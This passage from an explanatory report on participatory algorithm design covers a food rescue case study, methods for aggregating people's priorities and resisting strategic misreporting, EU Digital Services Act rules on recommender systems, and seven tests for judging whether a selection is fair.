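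Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with the staff's.

| Measure | Staff's choices | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 is equal, 100 is one recipient getting everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the areas served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
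| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

A random choice of recipient was even more equal, at 32 on the first measure, but did not favour poorer areas. The algorithm did better than the staff on both fairness and distance. However, this was a simulation, and in practice recipients might have refused food or volunteers might have turned down the drives. The researchers also did not compare the algorithm with one that the staff had designed alone, so much of the gain may have come from using software that considered every recipient each time, regardless of who set the weights.

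After taking part, participants said they trusted the algorithm and the charity more, and staff learned that volunteers minded driving less than they had assumed. One volunteer, however, came to trust the charity less when she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access, although she still thought the algorithm was fair. Peixoto's point about people outside the room applies strongly here, because nobody who ate the food took part. This was partly because the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at food pantries spoke for them. All but one of the participants were white.

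Lee and colleagues planned to put the system into use next, but *The Right to AI* (2025), which reviews nine participatory projects, still describes the outcome as "prototype participatory algorithms". Theorists have since used the participants' answers as test data.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) examines how to merge models of individual people's priorities into one. The usual method averages everyone's weights. If 60% of people want to send food to the poorest areas first and 40% want exactly the reverse, the average produces the majority's ranking every time. The paper proposes averaging angles instead. It represents each person's priorities as an arrow and chooses the direction with the smallest sum of squared angles to all the arrows, weighted by the size of each group. The two groups' arrows point in opposite directions, so the compromise lies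 72 degrees from the majority's and 108 from the minority's. If the recipients' characteristics are spread evenly in all directions, the resulting ranking agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs of recipients and with the minority on 40%.

In this extreme example, the compromise relies mostly on factors that neither group cares about, so neither may find it satisfying. With the real data from 19 of the food rescue participants, the choice of method made little difference because their priorities were fairly similar. The least satisfied person agreed with the collective ranking on about 58% of pairs under every method. A gap appeared only when the researchers kept just the two most divisive factors. The least satisfied person then agreed on about 10% of pairs under ordinary averaging and 15% under the new method.

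Participants might also lie about their priorities. Lee and colleagues thought it would be virtually impossible to gain from this, since each model votes on many unpredictable donations. Still, the manager of a large pantry could overstate the importance of size. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes rules under which nobody gains by lying. One of them picks a participant at random and follows that person's model. A false answer can only hurt the person who gave it, because it matters only when the draw picks them. But the draw may pick somebody whose priorities nearly everyone else rejects. The alternative is to count only which of two options each person prefers, not how strongly, so exaggeration has no effect.

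### What the law requires

Since February 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required all platforms except those run by small companies to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use to decide what users see, why some criteria matter more than others, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests. Every year they must assess whether their systems endanger fundamental rights, civic debate or elections, and reduce the risks they find. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

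Courts can enforce users' choice of feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back to the standard one. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal.

These rules help readers more than they help people seeking an audience. If a platform demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms, it has to give the author reasons and a way to complain. It has no such duty to a tenants' group whose petition ranks low because the model predicts few replies. The law also does not tell platforms which values to rank by or require them to publish the exact weights they use. A council's participation site probably falls outside these rules, which cover services that companies normally provide for payment or fund through advertising.

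EU data protection law gives people some protection against fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, but a decision not to fund a playground is rarely about one person. Applicants to a public fund usually have to rely on administrative law, which in many countries requires officials to act within their powers and for relevant reasons. In the United States, the state laws in *Moody* would also have made platforms explain individual removals. The Supreme Court did not decide whether a state may require that.

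### Seven tests for a selection

No criterion is neutral by every measure, so a selection needs other qualities that give people whose initiatives were not chosen a reason to accept it. This applies whether a feed, a formula or a committee makes the selection.

1. **Authority.** Can the people who set the criterion point to a law, a mandate, ownership or an agreement that entitles them to do so? If not, even a sensible choice depends on whoever happened to have access to the system, and residents don't know whom to ask for a change.
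2. **Stated criteria.** Did they publish the objective, the weights and the exclusions before proposals came in? Applicants can then decide whether to apply, and organisers can't fit the rule to a favourite.
3. **Reasons.** Does each unsuccessful group learn why it lost? It has to be the reason that produced the decision, because an explanation written afterwards can hide the mistake that the group needs to find.
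4. **A way to contest.** Can the group take its case to someone who has the power to change the result, and do so before the money has gone? A helpline that can only explain the software doesn't correct anything.
5. **Resistance to capture.** How much would it cost to swing the result with fake participants or a paid campaign, compared with what the winner gains? The defences also need checking, since they can shut out honest groups that organise well.
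6. **Review of outcomes.** Does someone independent look at who wins and loses over several rounds, by more than one measure and including proposals that dropped out early? Nobody can guarantee even effects in advance, so the only way to find a lasting pattern is to look for it.
7. **Other routes.** Where can a refused group go next? Every criterion misses some good projects, and a second fund with a different criterion may catch them. If every fund in a region uses the same model, a single error can leave a group with nowhere to apply.
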